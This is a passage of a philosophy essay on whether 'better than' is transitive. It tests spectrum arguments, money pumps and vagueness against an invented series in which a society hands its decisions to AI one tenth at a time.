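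Suppose that a point of correction power is worth 0.4 points of decision quality. Each handover then gains 5 points and loses 4, a net improvement of one point, so S10 ends up 10 points better than S0. Suppose also that self-government is worth 20 points, in addition to the value of people's power to correct particular decisions. If self-government counts only when S0 and S10 are compared directly, every handover is still an improvement but S10 is worse than S0 by 10 points, which is the cycle the defender wants.

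On the rival reading, self-government is a feature of each state. S0 has all 20 points and S10 has none, so the society must lose the points along the way. If it loses them all at the sixth handover, that handover makes things worse by 19 points. If it loses two at each handover, every handover makes things worse by one point. However we spread the loss, the society loses 20 points of self-government over the ten handovers and gains only 10 points otherwise, so at least one handover must make things worse. Claim 2 is then false, and the example gives no reason to reject transitivity.

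Dancy examined a proposal of the same form. Three options get scores on six principles, but the sixth principle applies only to A and C:

| Option | Total on principles 1 to 5 | Principle 6 |
|---|---|---|
| A | 9 | −2 |
| B | 6 | does not apply |
| C | 2 | 10 |

If we leave out the sixth principle whenever we compare something with B, A beats B by 9 to 6 and B beats C by 6 to 2. But C beats A by 12 to 7, because the sixth principle counts in that comparison. Dancy asks why B shouldn't get a zero on the sixth principle instead. The totals would then be 7 for A, 6 for B and 12 for C, so C would come first and there would be no cycle.

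He compares this to the view that fidelity counts for or against married people but is irrelevant to judging the unmarried. On this view, a husband's affairs still count against him when we compare him with a bachelor. A consideration can therefore matter to a comparison even if it applies to only one of the things compared.

The defender of the delegation cycle has a weaker case than someone who leaves B's score blank, because we can ask how far people govern themselves in each of the eleven states. Nothing in the delegation case corresponds to the extra people, who are absent from A. The defender could reply that a tenth of the decisions is too little to affect who rules, but if that is true of all ten handovers, it's hard to see how people come to rule in S0 and not in S10. If each handover has a small effect, that is a small loss, and the defender has given no reason to leave it out of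 the comparison.

We might also confuse what a state is compared with and how it came about. Dancy accuses Temkin of this confusion, and the delegation series makes it easy because the society reaches each state from the one we compare it with. Losing some self-government may not be objectionable, for instance, if people give it up freely. But that is a point about the state's history, which we can include among its own features. "S10, reached through ten free votes" can have a fixed score just as S10 can. If free consent does remove the objection, it removes it for all ten handovers together, and S10 is not worse than S0.

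The example of Thesiger's camel journey doesn't help the defender either. The journey would have lost value if a car had become available, but the society in S0 could already hand its decisions to AI, whether we compare it with S1 or S10.

### Does comparative value lead to cycles?

Even if value is comparative, cycles don't automatically follow. Handfield's *Essentially Comparative Value does not Threaten Transitivity* illustrates this with an invented relation. One object is "more fleepish" than another if it is at least two inches taller, and otherwise the two are unranked. A 14-inch object is more fleepish than a 12-inch one, but a 13-inch object is unranked against both. No object has its own degree of fleepishness. If they all did, the 13-inch object's degree would have to equal those of the other two, which differ from each other. Yet "more fleepish than" is transitive, because two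 gaps of at least two inches always add up to more than two inches.

Handfield also considers the possibility that the ranking of two outcomes depends on the whole set of available options. The shortfalls in the mere addition table depend on the available options in this way. The ranking within each row is transitive, including in the last row, where all three populations are available. The cycle appears only when we take one comparison from each of the first three rows, which changes the available options from one comparison to the next. According to Handfield, Temkin's examples all mix comparisons in this way.

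Temkin would answer that we need to use results from one choice in another. If I have found that apples are better than bananas and bananas better than carrots, I should be able to use this when I choose between apples and carrots. Handfield thinks it matters more that, within any one choice, at least one option is not worse than any other. He adds that if we mix comparisons from different choices, we could lose asymmetry as well as transitivity. In the table, for example, A+ is better than A when they are the only options, but A is better than A+ when B is also available.

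In the delegation series, claims 2 and 3 could then both be true without any real cycle. Each claim would be about a choice between two states, and we couldn't infer from either how the eleven states rank when all are available. A society could approve ten handovers, correctly judging each better than staying put when those were the only two options, and still not know whether it should have gone beyond S4. To find out, it would have to consider the whole series at once.

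Suppose "better than" is transitive and, for any two of the eleven states, either one is better or they are equally good. We could then number the states from worst to best, giving equal states the same number, and the numbers would do everything that fixed scores do. Handfield takes this to suggest, though not to prove, that anyone who gives up fixed values has to accept either intransitivity or incommensurability, which means that for some pairs neither option is better and they are not equally good.

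Of the two, Handfield prefers incommensurability. Many philosophers already believe in it, and some have used it to explain spectrum cases. It also makes exploitation easier to avoid. Someone who can't rank two options can adopt a policy of keeping what they have, whereas someone with cyclic preferences may have to act against those preferences. If Handfield is right, some of the handovers may be neither better nor worse than staying put, and claim 2 is false.

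So the Essentially Comparative View at most allows cycles. Temkin now calls his spectrum arguments "impossibility arguments" and no longer claims that cycles exist. Horta argues in *In Defense of the Internal Aspects View* that giving up transitivity wouldn't solve the problem that spectrum arguments raise. Temkin disputes this, but Horta has a point about decisions, because a society that accepted the delegation cycle would still have to live in one of the eleven states, each of which would be worse than some other.

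### Fixed values that still form a cycle

So far the only threat to transitivity has come from values that change with the comparison. Persson (2014), in *Internal or External Grounds for the Nontransitivity of “Better/Worse than”*, argues that the Internal Aspects View can threaten it too. Two outcomes might differ slightly in their features and still be exactly equal in value, and several such differences might add up to one that does affect value. This would do little to support the delegation cycle, because it would make neighbouring states equally good, whereas claim 2 requires each handover to be an improvement.

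Muñoz's proposal comes closer. Three people have to choose one snack for the group, and the numbers show how much each person would benefit from each snack.

| Snack | Alan | Betty | Chico | Group total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Apples | 10 | 0 | 1 | 11 |
| Bananas | 5 | 2 | 0 | 7 |
| Cherries | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 |

If we add up the numbers, apples come first, then bananas, then cherries. But suppose one snack is better than another if it is better for most of the three people. Then apples beat bananas because they are better for Alan and Chico, bananas beat cherries because they are better for Alan and Betty, and cherries beat apples because they are better for Betty and Chico. Muñoz turns this voting problem, known as Condorcet's paradox, into a theory of value by replacing the three people with three dimensions along which an outcome can be good.

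The cycle comes entirely from the rule for combining the dimensions. The value of apples is (10, 0, 1) whatever we compare them with, and each dimension has one vote in every comparison. Muñoz uses majority rule only to show that a cycle can arise this way, and thinks it a poor theory of value because it ignores how much better one option is than another. For example, cherries would still beat apples even if Alan cared a million times as much as he does.

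Majority rule doesn't produce a cycle in the delegation series. If decision quality and correction power are the only dimensions, every comparison is a tie. We could break the ties by splitting decision quality into speed, accuracy and consistency and assuming that all three rise with every handover. The later state then wins each comparison by three to one, and S10 beats S0 by the same margin. If we instead split correction power into the power to see, contest and reverse decisions, the earlier state wins each comparison, and S0 beats S10.

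A lot depends on how we count the dimensions. Muñoz suggests having exactly one for each genuine and distinct way in which things can be good, which is sensible but won't settle every dispute. The count doesn't matter for the question of cycles, because each dimension moves in the same direction throughout the series. The dimensions on which S1 is better than S0 are also the ones on which S10 is better than S0, so the dimensions that outweigh the others at each handover also outweigh them when we compare the two ends.

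To get a cycle, different dimensions would have to suffer at different handovers. Most of them must improve each time, yet most must end up lower than they began. Here is an invented example with two handovers:

| State | Speed | Fairness | Correction power |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| After one handover | 2 | 3 | 1 |
| After two handovers | 3 | 1 | 2 |

AI might first take over benefit claims, handling them faster and more evenly but leaving nobody able to appeal. It might then take over appeals, which would speed things up again and restore some chance of correction, but favour people who know how to phrase a complaint. Each handover improves two of the three dimensions, but the original state is better than the final one on fairness and correction power. Adding the scores would give each state six points, so by that method none is better than another.

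In a longer series, the falls would have to be larger than the rises. Correction power might grow a little at nine handovers, as appeal procedures improve, and collapse at the one that removes the last official with authority to overturn a decision. Fairness might follow the same pattern but collapse at a different handover. Under majority rule, both of these handovers would count as improvements as long as the other dimensions rose, because a collapse in one dimension counts no more than a slight fall. This is a reason to reject majority rule, since few people who cared about correction power would call a handover an improvement overall if correction power collapsed and decisions became only slightly faster and fairer.

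Other rules can produce cycles without treating a large loss the same as a small one. Handfield defines another relation, "more ertnog than", which ranks two objects by height if their heights differ by at least two inches and by weight otherwise. In Muñoz's example of a cycle, A is 11 inches tall and weighs 5 pounds, B is 12 inches and 4 pounds, and C is 13 inches and 3 pounds. A is more ertnog than B, and B than C, because each is heavier than the next, but C is more ertnog than A because it is two inches taller. The threshold rule that produced cycles in the delegation series works the same way, with correction power in place of height and decision quality in place of weight. Muñoz treats Temkin's spectrum of populations similarly, ranking populations by quality of life if it differs greatly and by total well-being otherwise. He calls these rules simplistic but far more plausible than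 majority rule.

A rule like this is probably the best option for someone who believes in the delegation cycle. Self-government can have a fixed score in every state, so Dancy's question about missing scores doesn't arise, but self-government decides a comparison only when the difference in scores is large. The believer still has to explain why a loss that outweighs everything else when it happens all at once should count for nothing when it happens a tenth at a time. Handfield didn't have to explain this for "ertnog", because he could define it however he liked.

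## Arguments that "better than" must be transitive

A rule like the one for "ertnog" gives believers in the delegation cycle a relation that runs in a circle. Many philosophers would reply that this relation can't be "better than". Some appeal to the meaning of the phrase, some to its connection with "good" and "bad", and some to what would happen to anyone who chose according to such a relation.

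### What "better" means

John Broome holds that the transitivity of "better than" is "an issue in semantics" (quoted in Pummer 2013, *The Ethics of Distribution*). On his view, "better than" means "more good than", and the meaning of "more … than" makes every comparative transitive. For example, if a piano is heavier than a sofa and the sofa is heavier than a chair, we can conclude that the piano is heavier than the chair without comparing them directly.

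Ordinary speech gives him some support. Dorr, Nebel and Zuehl (2022), in *The case for comparability*, point out that it sounds almost contradictory to call the soup better than the salad and the salad better than the dessert, but deny that the soup is better than the dessert. They also use Wheeler's example of an invented word, "glof". If John is glofer than Mary and Mary is glofer than Fred, we know that John is glofer than Fred, even without knowing what "glof" means. The inference seems to come from the ending "-er" rather than from the particular adjective.

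Pummer reports a counterexample from Temkin. Suppose we call one thing "larger" than another if it is either taller or heavier. If C is taller than A, A is taller than B, and B is heavier than C, then A is larger than B, B is larger than C, and C is larger than A. Dorr and colleagues respond to cases like this by saying that, with enough effort, one could use "more westerly" so that Tokyo is more westerly than New York, New York than Istanbul, and Istanbul than Tokyo. But that meaning would be attached to the whole phrase, rather than coming from the combination of "more" and "westerly". Similarly, "more ertnog than" only looks like a comparative, since Handfield defined the phrase without saying what it is for an object to be ertnog.

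Michael Huemer argues that to call x better than y is to say that x has a higher degree of goodness, and that a thing's degree of goodness is a property of that thing alone. Transitivity then follows as it did for fixed scores. However, the second premise is very close to the Internal Aspects View, which Temkin doubts. It is also not quite enough to guarantee transitivity, because the snacks Muñoz describes have fixed values in three dimensions and still form a cycle. Huemer also needs the degrees of goodness to lie along a single line.

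Temkin doesn't object to Broome's usage, and he grants that there may be a sense of "better than" that is transitive by definition. But he is interested in what he calls the reason-involving sense, in which A is better than B if, from an impartial perspective, there is most reason to rank A as more desirable, given everything relevant to comparing the two. We can't learn from a dictionary whether rankings made in this way are transitive.

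Although Pummer accepts transitivity, he agrees with Temkin that it isn't merely a convention about words. He assumes that if A is better than B, we have more reason to bring about A, other things being equal. Suppose we must bring about either two years of torture or an immensely long hangnail pain. If every step of the pain spectrum is sound, transitivity implies that the hangnail pain is worse, so we should choose the torture. Without transitivity, we may be free to choose the hangnail pain instead. If transitivity were merely a convention, we could change which one we ought to choose by changing our vocabulary, and clearly we can't.

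Dorr and colleagues agree that the dispute is substantive but deny that this takes it out of logic. They claim that transitivity is a necessary truth about comparatives, not that everyone who understands the words must accept it. They also apply transitivity to phrases such as "more reason", which matters for Pummer's version of the link between value and reasons. If there is more reason to choose S1 than S0, more reason to choose S2 than S1, and so on, then by the logic of "more" there is more reason to choose S10 than S0. This argument is harder to apply to Temkin's definition, which compares the reasons for ranking A above B with the reasons for ranking B above A. When we turn to B and C, we weigh a different set of reasons. We can't combine these comparisons into a chain unless reasons keep the same strength from one comparison to the next, which is the point in dispute.

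The linguistic evidence puts the burden of proof on anyone who thinks "better than" can form cycles. It can't settle the matter, because Dorr and colleagues don't examine the spectrum arguments and say only that they find the case for transitivity far more compelling.

### Mixing good and bad

Nebel has an argument that doesn't rely on transitivity. In the pain spectrum, the pain gets slightly milder and lasts twice as long at each step, from one year of agony in A to 2^25 years of very mild pain in Z. Nebel adds three years of ecstasy to every outcome.

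Suppose that three years of ecstasy are just enough to make up for one year of agony, so that A is neither good nor bad overall. Anyone who thinks this requires more ecstasy, or less agony, can change the durations. Since every outcome includes the same ecstasy, people who judged the original series in the usual way should likewise judge that each outcome in this one is worse than the one before it, but that A is worse than Z.

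Nebel then introduces the badness principle: if x is bad and y is worse than x, then y is bad too. This leads to the following problem.

1. D is bad, because it contains eight years of pain not much milder than agony, and only three years of ecstasy.
2. E is worse than D, so E is bad.
3. F is worse than E, so F is bad, and the same reasoning applies to each later outcome down to Z.
4. A is worse than Z, so A is bad.

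But A isn't bad, because we chose the amount of ecstasy to make it neutral. Each step compares two outcomes and concludes only that one of them is bad. It never concludes that E or F is worse than some outcome further back, so the argument doesn't depend on transitivity.

There are 23 comparisons on the way from D through Z and back to A. D is bad and A is not, so in at least one of these comparisons, something bad must be better than something that isn't bad. If Z is bad, for example, this happens in the last comparison, where Z is supposed to be better than A.

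The conflict would arise even if no amount of pleasure could make up for a year of agony, as Edmund Gurney held in the nineteenth century. A would then be bad, but enough pleasure could surely make up for the mild discomfort in Z, so some outcomes in the series would still be bad and others not.

Nebel thinks his most compelling series is one that varies the pleasure as well as the pain.

| Outcome | Pleasure | Pain |
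|---|---|---|
| A | 100,663,296 years, mild | 1 year, agony |
| B | 50,331,648 years, slightly more intense | 2 years, slightly milder |
| … | … | … |
| Y | 6 years, a little short of ecstasy | 16,777,216 years, slightly worse than in Z |
| Z | 3 years, ecstasy | 33,554,432 years, very mild |

Each step halves the duration of the pleasure and doubles the duration of the pain, but makes the pleasure slightly more intense and the pain slightly milder. So each outcome seems much worse than the one before. Yet to people who share the usual judgments about torture and hangnails, A seems bad and Z seems good. If A is bad, then by the badness principle B is bad, and so is C, and so on to Z. By the matching goodness principle, whatever is better than something good is itself good, so if Z is good, then Y is good, and so on back to A.

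### Can something good be worse than something that isn't?

Someone who believes in cycles could reject the two principles. Nebel replies that both are instances of a rule most linguists accept for adjectives that come in degrees, which he calls monotonicity: if x is tall and y is taller than x, then y is tall. The rule applies only when the standard for "tall" stays the same. A short basketball player is taller than a tall five-year-old, but this isn't a counterexample, because "tall" means something different for each of them.

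Monotonicity follows from both of the main theories of such adjectives. According to the first, being tall means reaching some standard of height, and anyone taller than a person who reaches the standard also reaches it. The second defines "taller than" in terms of "tall", so that y is taller than x if there is some group relative to which y counts as tall and x doesn't. If x were tall and y were not, even though y was taller than x, then by this definition x would also be taller than y, which is impossible.

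Temkin replies with the example of a row of heads, each with many more hairs than the one before but a slightly less even covering. Each head seems hairier than the one before, yet the final head has a bald spot six inches across and counts as bald. Temkin suggests that we use different criteria for "hairy" and "hairier than", and that the same may be true of "good" and "better than". Nebel finds this hard to believe, because if extra hair can make up for a less even covering when we compare two heads, it should also count when we ask whether a head is hairy. He adds that someone who rejects monotonicity still has to explain why a small drop in intensity can determine whether an outcome is bad but not whether it is worse than its neighbour.

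Nebel also appeals to what we have reason to want. If the goodness principle is false, we might have strong reason to want x, and even stronger reason to want y than x, but no strong reason to want y. Or we might want x and prefer y to x without wanting y at all. Nebel thinks probably no one could be in that state of mind. He can't imagine it, though he can imagine intransitive preferences and notes that people often seem to have them.

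We could instead say that nothing is good or bad, and that things are only better or worse. J. M. E. McTaggart considered treating "good" like "tall", so that a life might count as good by one standard and bad by another. But he thought that a life of nothing but undeserved suffering makes the world worse, and that the best explanation is that the life is simply bad. Nebel himself objects that the puzzle reappears as soon as we pick one standard and stick to it. For instance, we could call an outcome good if it is better than a world without any conscious beings.

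This is the weakest point in Nebel's case. If "good" is defined as "better than an empty world", the goodness principle means that if x is better than an empty world, and y is better than x, then y is better than an empty world. That is an instance of transitivity, which people who believe "better than" can run in cycles reject. Nebel's argument is independent of transitivity only if "good" means more than "better than a chosen benchmark". Most people probably think it does, at least when they are talking about years of agony.

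Nebel also considers whether "better" might depend on a reference point. Robert Adams discussed the case of Helen Keller, who lost her sight and hearing as a small child. Beforehand, one could reasonably hope that she would be spared. But a life with sight and hearing would have contained little of what she came to care about, so she could reasonably not wish for it when she looked back. If our reference point moves along a spectrum, each of our judgments may be right from the point where we make it. Nebel replies that we can judge the whole series from one neutral position, such as that of someone deciding which life to create, and that the same comparisons still seem right.

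The delegation series might be different. The people in S5 judge the next handover against the life they know, and by S8 they are used to having little say. A group founding a new society could consider all eleven states at once without being used to any of them, and it is far from obvious that they would find S10 better than S9. If they didn't, then from their neutral position claim 2 would be false and there would be no cycle to explain.

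### What Nebel's argument does to the delegation series

Suppose S0 is a good society, though a badly run one. S1 is better than S0, so by the goodness principle S1 is good. S2 is better than S1, so it is good too. Ten applications of the principle show that S10 is good. Anyone who calls S10 a catastrophe must therefore deny that S0 is good, deny that one of the handovers was an improvement, or reject the goodness principle.

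Rejecting the principle looks especially bad here. If S0 is good and S10 is not, some handover replaces a good society with one that isn't good. If it is the tenth, people in S9 live in a good society and people in S10 live in a catastrophe, yet the handover was supposedly an improvement. If it is an earlier one, the change is less dramatic, but a society that isn't good is still supposed to be better than the good one it replaced.

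Claim 3 is only that S10 is worse than S0. A defender of the cycle could therefore hold that all eleven states are good and S10 is just less good than S0, which is consistent with the goodness principle. But Nebel's method of adding something to every outcome can be used to argue against this position. Suppose every state also suffers from the same severe drought, just bad enough to make S0 neutral. If the drought doesn't affect how the states compare, each handover is still an improvement and S0 is still better than S10. Some later state, perhaps S9 with its excellent decisions, will presumably be good despite the drought. Then S10 is good, because it is better than S9, and S0 is good, because it is better than S10. This contradicts the assumption that the drought makes S0 neutral. To avoid the contradiction, the defender would have to explain why a drought common to all the states should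 change their order.

Nebel suspects that spectrum arguments are really sorites arguments. His argument means that anyone who says every handover is an improvement must give up an obvious link between "good" and "better" as well as transitivity. It doesn't show which handover fails to be an improvement.

### Paying to go round in circles

The best-known argument against cyclic preferences dates from 1955. Gustafsson (2022) presents it in *Money-Pump Arguments* as a story about a dean and a new professor. The professor has an offer of a full professorship at $5,000, but prefers an assistant professorship at $6,000 to that offer, an associate professorship at $5,500 to the assistant professorship, and the original offer to the associate professorship. The dean charges $20 for each swap to a preferred contract. After three swaps, the professor has the original contract again and is $60 poorer,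 and the dean can repeat the process.

A money pump for the delegation series needs someone who can restore S0, which the people in S10 can't do. Suppose, then, that a national ministry decides how much of a province's government to hand over to AI. Like the defender of the cycle discussed earlier, the ministry counts each handover as a net gain of one point but ranks S0 ten points above S10, because it counts self-government only when comparing those two directly. It values each point at $2 million.

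A contractor offers the first handover for $1 million. The ministry values it at $2 million and accepts. It accepts the next nine for the same reason, spending $10 million in total. The contractor then offers to restore S0 for another $10 million. The ministry thinks S0 is better than S10 by $20 million, so it accepts this too. It is now back at S0 with $20 million less, and it still values the first handover at $2 million, so the cycle can repeat until a budget of $100 million runs out after five rounds.

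A ministry can do better if it foresees that it will pay to return to S0 once it reaches S10. The tenth handover would then leave it back at S0 with a large bill, and it ranks S9 nine points above S0. It therefore buys nine handovers and stops. It has paid $9 million, but it is in a state that it prefers to the one it started in.

Another reply is to go as far as S10 and refuse the last trade. Pummer quotes Rachels as saying that a rational person will reject the principle that it is always wise to give up something to get something better. *Rational choice and the transitivity of betterness* (Handfield 2014) discusses a passage in which Temkin says something similar. Temkin argues that people want their lives to go well, and going broke would prevent that, so they have a reason not to keep acting on cyclic preferences. In his view, the money pump shows at most that it would be irrational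 to keep such preferences while repeatedly acting on them.

Pummer goes further and argues that the pump doesn't support transitivity. He considers a version by Huemer, which relies on the premise that if it is rational to do x, and rational to do y whether or not one does x, then it is rational to do both. Pummer thinks this seems true only because we take transitivity for granted. If there really were a cycle, it would be foolish to press a button that made all the trades at once, but each trade could still be rational when it was the only one on offer. The ministry would never sign a single $20 million contract for ten handovers and their reversal, but that doesn't show that any of its eleven decisions was wrong. Believing in a cycle could also cost the ministry money, which might be a practical reason to avoid the belief but isn't evidence that the belief is false. In a later article,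 Pummer still says that such arguments for transitivity fail.

### A pump that works against foresight

Much of the recent work on money pumps is about agents who plan ahead. In *A Deluxe Money Pump*, Dougherty answers the objection that agents with foresight can avoid being pumped. He changes the trades and appeals to dominance, the idea that one shouldn't choose an option that does worse whatever happens. In *A Simpler, More Compelling Money Pump with Foresight*, Gustafsson and Rabinowicz (2020) look for a pump that works against such agents without the questionable assumption that they would keep choosing rationally, and trust themselves to do so, even after an irrational choice.

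The pump that Gustafsson uses for cycles of any length fits the delegation series well, because nobody ever has to return from S10. The province is in S0, and the ministry knows that the contractor will make these offers in order:

1. Pay $5 million, and the contractor will go away and leave the province in S0.
2. Move straight to S10, for free.
3. Move straight to S9, for free.
4. And so on, down to the eleventh and last offer, a move to S1.

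Accepting any offer ends the process. If the ministry refuses all eleven, the province stays in S0 and the ministry pays nothing.

The ministry can predict its choices by working backwards from the last offer. If that offer came, the ministry would accept it, because it prefers S1 to S0. At the tenth offer it would therefore be choosing between S2 now and S1 later, and would take S2. By the same reasoning it would take S3 over S2 at the ninth offer, and so on back to the second offer, where it would take S10 over S9. So at the first offer it is choosing between S0 with a $5 million bill and S10. The ministry thinks S0 is better by $20 million, so it pays $5 million to keep S0, which it could have kept for free.

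Foresight doesn't help here, since it is what leads the ministry to pay. Pummer's objection to combining separate trades doesn't apply either, because the ministry makes only one. Gustafsson's premise is that rationality shouldn't depend on luck, so preferences are irrational if they would force someone to act irrationally in even one possible situation. He doesn't claim that cyclic preferences are likely to cost anyone money. One could object that the situation isn't possible. That would be a fair objection to the simple pump if nobody could ever undo S10, but it has less force against a list of one-way offers.

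The ministry's remaining escape is to resolve at the start to refuse every offer, and to stick to this. It would then turn down S1 when offered it, even though it preferred S1 to S0 and nothing else was still at stake. Gustafsson rules this out by assuming that only the options still ahead should affect a choice. He defends the assumption at length, but people who think it can be rational to keep to a plan will not readily accept it.

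There is also a gap between Gustafsson's conclusion, that cyclic preferences are irrational, and claims 2 and 3, which are about which states are better. Temkin's reason-involving sense of "better than" closes much of this gap. If S1 is better than S0 in this sense, and so on round the cycle, then we have most reason to rank the states in a circle, and if Gustafsson is right, it is irrational to have preferences that match this ranking. A believer in cycles could accept that it is sometimes irrational for our preferences to match what is better, or could say that the $5 million is the price of living in a world with cyclic values and doesn't reveal a mistake. Both replies are coherent, but they make it harder to see how judgments about betterness would help someone who has to decide.

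### Choosing when every option is worse than another

Handfield thinks the real problem is that a cycle can leave people with no guidance about what to choose, even when nobody is selling anything. He describes a series of twelve experiences that runs from a month of excruciating torture, through food poisoning, flu and migraine, to many years of mosquito-bite discomfort. If these form a cycle, each is worse than some other, so a rule of choosing an option that nothing else beats excludes all twelve. Someone offered any of them might as well pick at random, and might pick the torture. Handfield considers this absurd, and observes that wanting to avoid going broke doesn't prevent it, because the choice is free.

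A society that could choose any of the eleven states would be in the same position. Some rules do a little better. One that Gustafsson describes excludes an option if some other option beats it and also beats everything it beats. On the ministry's ranking, this excludes S1 to S8, because S9 beats each of them and everything they beat, and leaves S0, S9 and S10. So the rule gives some guidance, but it permits S10 even though S0 is available and better.

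Nebel points out that the loss of guidance would be less serious if we could at least tell good options from bad ones and avoid the bad. His mixed series threatens this too, because anyone who keeps the cycle by giving up the goodness and badness principles must accept that a bad option can be better than one that isn't bad.

Transitivity also matters because people usually choose among many options by comparing two at a time and dropping the loser, as Temkin's car buyer did. When the options form a cycle, the result depends on the order of the comparisons. In each row of the next table, the first two states are compared, then the winner is compared with the third, and so on, again using the ministry's ranking.

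| Order of comparison | Winner |
|---|---|
| S0, S1, S2 and so on up to S10 | S10 |
| S1, S2 and so on up to S10, then S0 | S0 |
| S6 up to S10, then S0, S5, and S1 to S4 | S5 |

In the first row, S0 is eliminated immediately, so it is never compared with S10, which it would have beaten. In the third row, S10 wins among the first five states but then loses to S0, and S5 beats S0 and the four remaining states. Any of the eleven states can win with a suitable order, even though every comparison is correct, so whoever chooses the order decides the outcome.

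Temkin accepts that such reasoning is deeply flawed if transitivity fails. He also notes that expected utility theory, which underlies much of economics and game theory, takes transitivity as a basic assumption. Our reliance on transitivity is a reason to look hard for a mistake elsewhere before giving it up, though it doesn't make transitivity true.

A society that hands over a tenth of its decisions at a time follows the order in the first row without having chosen it. At each stage it compares its present state with the next one and has no occasion to reconsider earlier states. If "better than" is not transitive, the society would also have to compare each new state with S0.

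## Vagueness and incommensurability: which step fails to be an improvement

Even someone who accepts transitivity has reason to compare each new state with S0. If they also think S0 is better than S10, they have to say that at least one of the ten handovers was not an improvement. Any answer about which one seems arbitrary, because each handover transfers the same share of decisions for the same gain in quality. Some philosophers reply that one step fails but it is indeterminate which. Others reply that at several steps neither state is better than the other.

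### Comparing every state with S0

One of Pummer's arguments relies on comparisons with the starting point. Each step of the pain spectrum relies on the principle that a slightly milder pain would be worse if it lasted long enough. Pummer calls this principle Tradeoffs, and it compares neighbouring pains with each other. A second principle, Tradeoffs*, compares each neighbour with some third pain, such as two years of torture. If a pain is worse than the torture, then a slightly milder pain would also be worse than the torture if it lasted long enough.

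Pummer thinks it would be very odd to accept the first principle and reject the second. People accept Tradeoffs because a large difference in duration seems able to make up for a slight difference in intensity. If it can do so when we compare the two pains with each other, it should also be able to when we compare each with torture.

With Tradeoffs*, the pain argument no longer needs transitivity:

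1. Three years of torture are worse than two years of torture.
2. So some number of years of slightly milder pain is worse than two years of torture.
3. So some number of years of a pain slightly milder than that is also worse than two years of torture, and so on.
4. So some number of years of hangnail pain is worse than two years of torture.

This is a true sorites argument, though it varies two things at once. Pummer compares it to an argument much like Temkin's row of heads. If a head isn't bald, then a head with many more hairs, slightly less spread out, isn't bald either. Repeating this step leads to the conclusion that a head isn't bald even when it is bare except for an incredibly dense ponytail growing from one square inch at the back.

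In the delegation series, claim 2 implies that gaining five points of decision quality outweighs losing ten points of correction power whenever we compare neighbours. The gain should then also outweigh the loss when we compare each neighbour with S0, so if S5 is better than S0, S6 should be too. S1 is better than S0 by claim 2, so S2 is better than S0, and so on up to S10, which contradicts claim 3. Each handover brings only a fixed gain, but Pummer notes that the link between the two principles is just as plausible for a fixed exchange, such as a doubling of duration.

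Anyone who believes in the cycle has to break this chain somewhere. Under the earlier rule with a threshold of ten points, it breaks at S2. Five points of quality make up for losing the second tenth of correction power when we compare S2 with S1, but not when we compare it with S0.

A sceptic about transitivity may suspect that Pummer still relies on it, because Tradeoffs and transitivity together imply Tradeoffs*. Pummer replies that Tradeoffs* covers only a special case, and that we find the link between the two principles attractive because it treats like cases alike. A defender of the Essentially Comparative View could answer that the cases are not alike, since different things may matter once we compare a state with S0. Pummer holds that the link remains appealing even on this view, just as Temkin still finds transitivity plausible. That seems right, but it doesn't settle how strong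 the appeal is. Pummer concludes only that the pain spectrum gives us at most a weak reason to reject transitivity. For the delegation series, his argument means that "every handover was an improvement" conflicts with claim 3 even if we don't assume transitivity.

### A spectrum argument that vagueness defuses

If the version without transitivity is a sorites argument, perhaps vagueness also explains what is wrong with the original. Thomas shows that this is possible by constructing a spectrum argument for which the explanation is clearly correct. It concerns a series of pleasures, from ecstatic to barely noticeable, each twice as long as the one before and slightly less intense. He says that one pleasure "outdoes" another if it is ecstatic for at least as long and contains more total pleasure (intensity added up over time).

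If two neighbouring pleasures are both ecstatic, the second is ecstatic for longer and contains more pleasure, so it outdoes the first. If neither is ecstatic, both spend no time in ecstasy, and the second again contains more pleasure. So each pleasure seems to outdo the one before. Since "outdoes" is transitive, the barely noticeable pleasure should outdo the ecstatic one, but it can't because it is never ecstatic.

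The chain fails at the step from an ecstatic pleasure to one that isn't ecstatic. We overlook this because "ecstatic" is vague and no slight drop in intensity seems enough to end ecstasy. Thomas proves that the main premise of this argument is equivalent to the main premise of an ordinary sorites argument about "ecstatic", so a solution to either argument solves both. He doesn't claim that "better than" means "outdoes". The example shows only that a spectrum argument with a transitive relation, attractive steps and an absurd conclusion can go wrong because of vagueness.

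"Better than" could be vague in a similar way, as comparatives often are, even when they sound precise. For example, it can be vague whether one head is hairier than another, because it is vague how the number of hairs weighs against how well they are spread. It may likewise be vague how decision quality weighs against correction power.

### Some handover fails, but none in particular

Thomas uses supervaluationism, one theory of vagueness among several, as an example. On this theory, a vague word has many acceptable sharp meanings. A statement is true if it is true on all of them, false if it is false on all of them, and indeterminate otherwise. "Tall" could mean "at least 180 centimetres" or "at least 181", so it is indeterminate whether someone of 180.5 centimetres is tall.

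Suppose again that self-government is worth 20 points, that each handover otherwise brings a net gain of one point, and that the society loses all 20 points at once. S3 is clearly self-governing and S8 clearly isn't, but self-government could end at any handover from the fourth to the eighth, depending on which acceptable precise definition we use. If S0 scores zero, the other states score as follows.

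| Handover that ends self-government | S3 | S4 | S5 | S6 | S7 | S8 | S10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fourth | 3 | −16 | −15 | −14 | −13 | −12 | −10 |
| Fifth | 3 | 4 | −15 | −14 | −13 | −12 | −10 |
| Sixth | 3 | 4 | 5 | −14 | −13 | −12 | −10 |
| Seventh | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | −13 | −12 | −10 |
| Eighth | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | −12 | −10 |

In every row S10 scores less than S0, so claim 3 is true. Every row also contains exactly one handover that makes things worse, so "every handover was an improvement" is false. But a different handover makes things worse in each row. The sixth, for example, is an improvement in four rows and makes things worse in one, so it is indeterminate whether it was an improvement. Nobody can correctly name the handover that failed, and more information about the society wouldn't help.

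It is strange that "some handover failed" is true when "this one failed" isn't true of any particular handover. Thomas answers that supervaluationism has the same strange consequence for "tall" and "ecstatic". We need some theory of vagueness anyway, and he thinks we shouldn't count its problems against this solution to spectrum arguments.

The theory also explains why each step is tempting. If the society handed over a thousandth of its decisions at a time, and self-government could end at any of 500 handovers, then each of those 500 would be an improvement under 499 of the 500 sharp meanings. Thomas calls the claim that such a handover is an improvement "nearly true", and suggests we may find nearly true claims hard to tell apart from true ones. He cites Dorothy Edgington's point that reasoning from a few nearly true premises is reliable, because the conclusion will be nearly true too.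 A long chain of such premises can end in a falsehood. So a society could sensibly rely on the claim that the next small handover is an improvement, but not on 500 such claims in a row.

### Do the steps have to make no difference?

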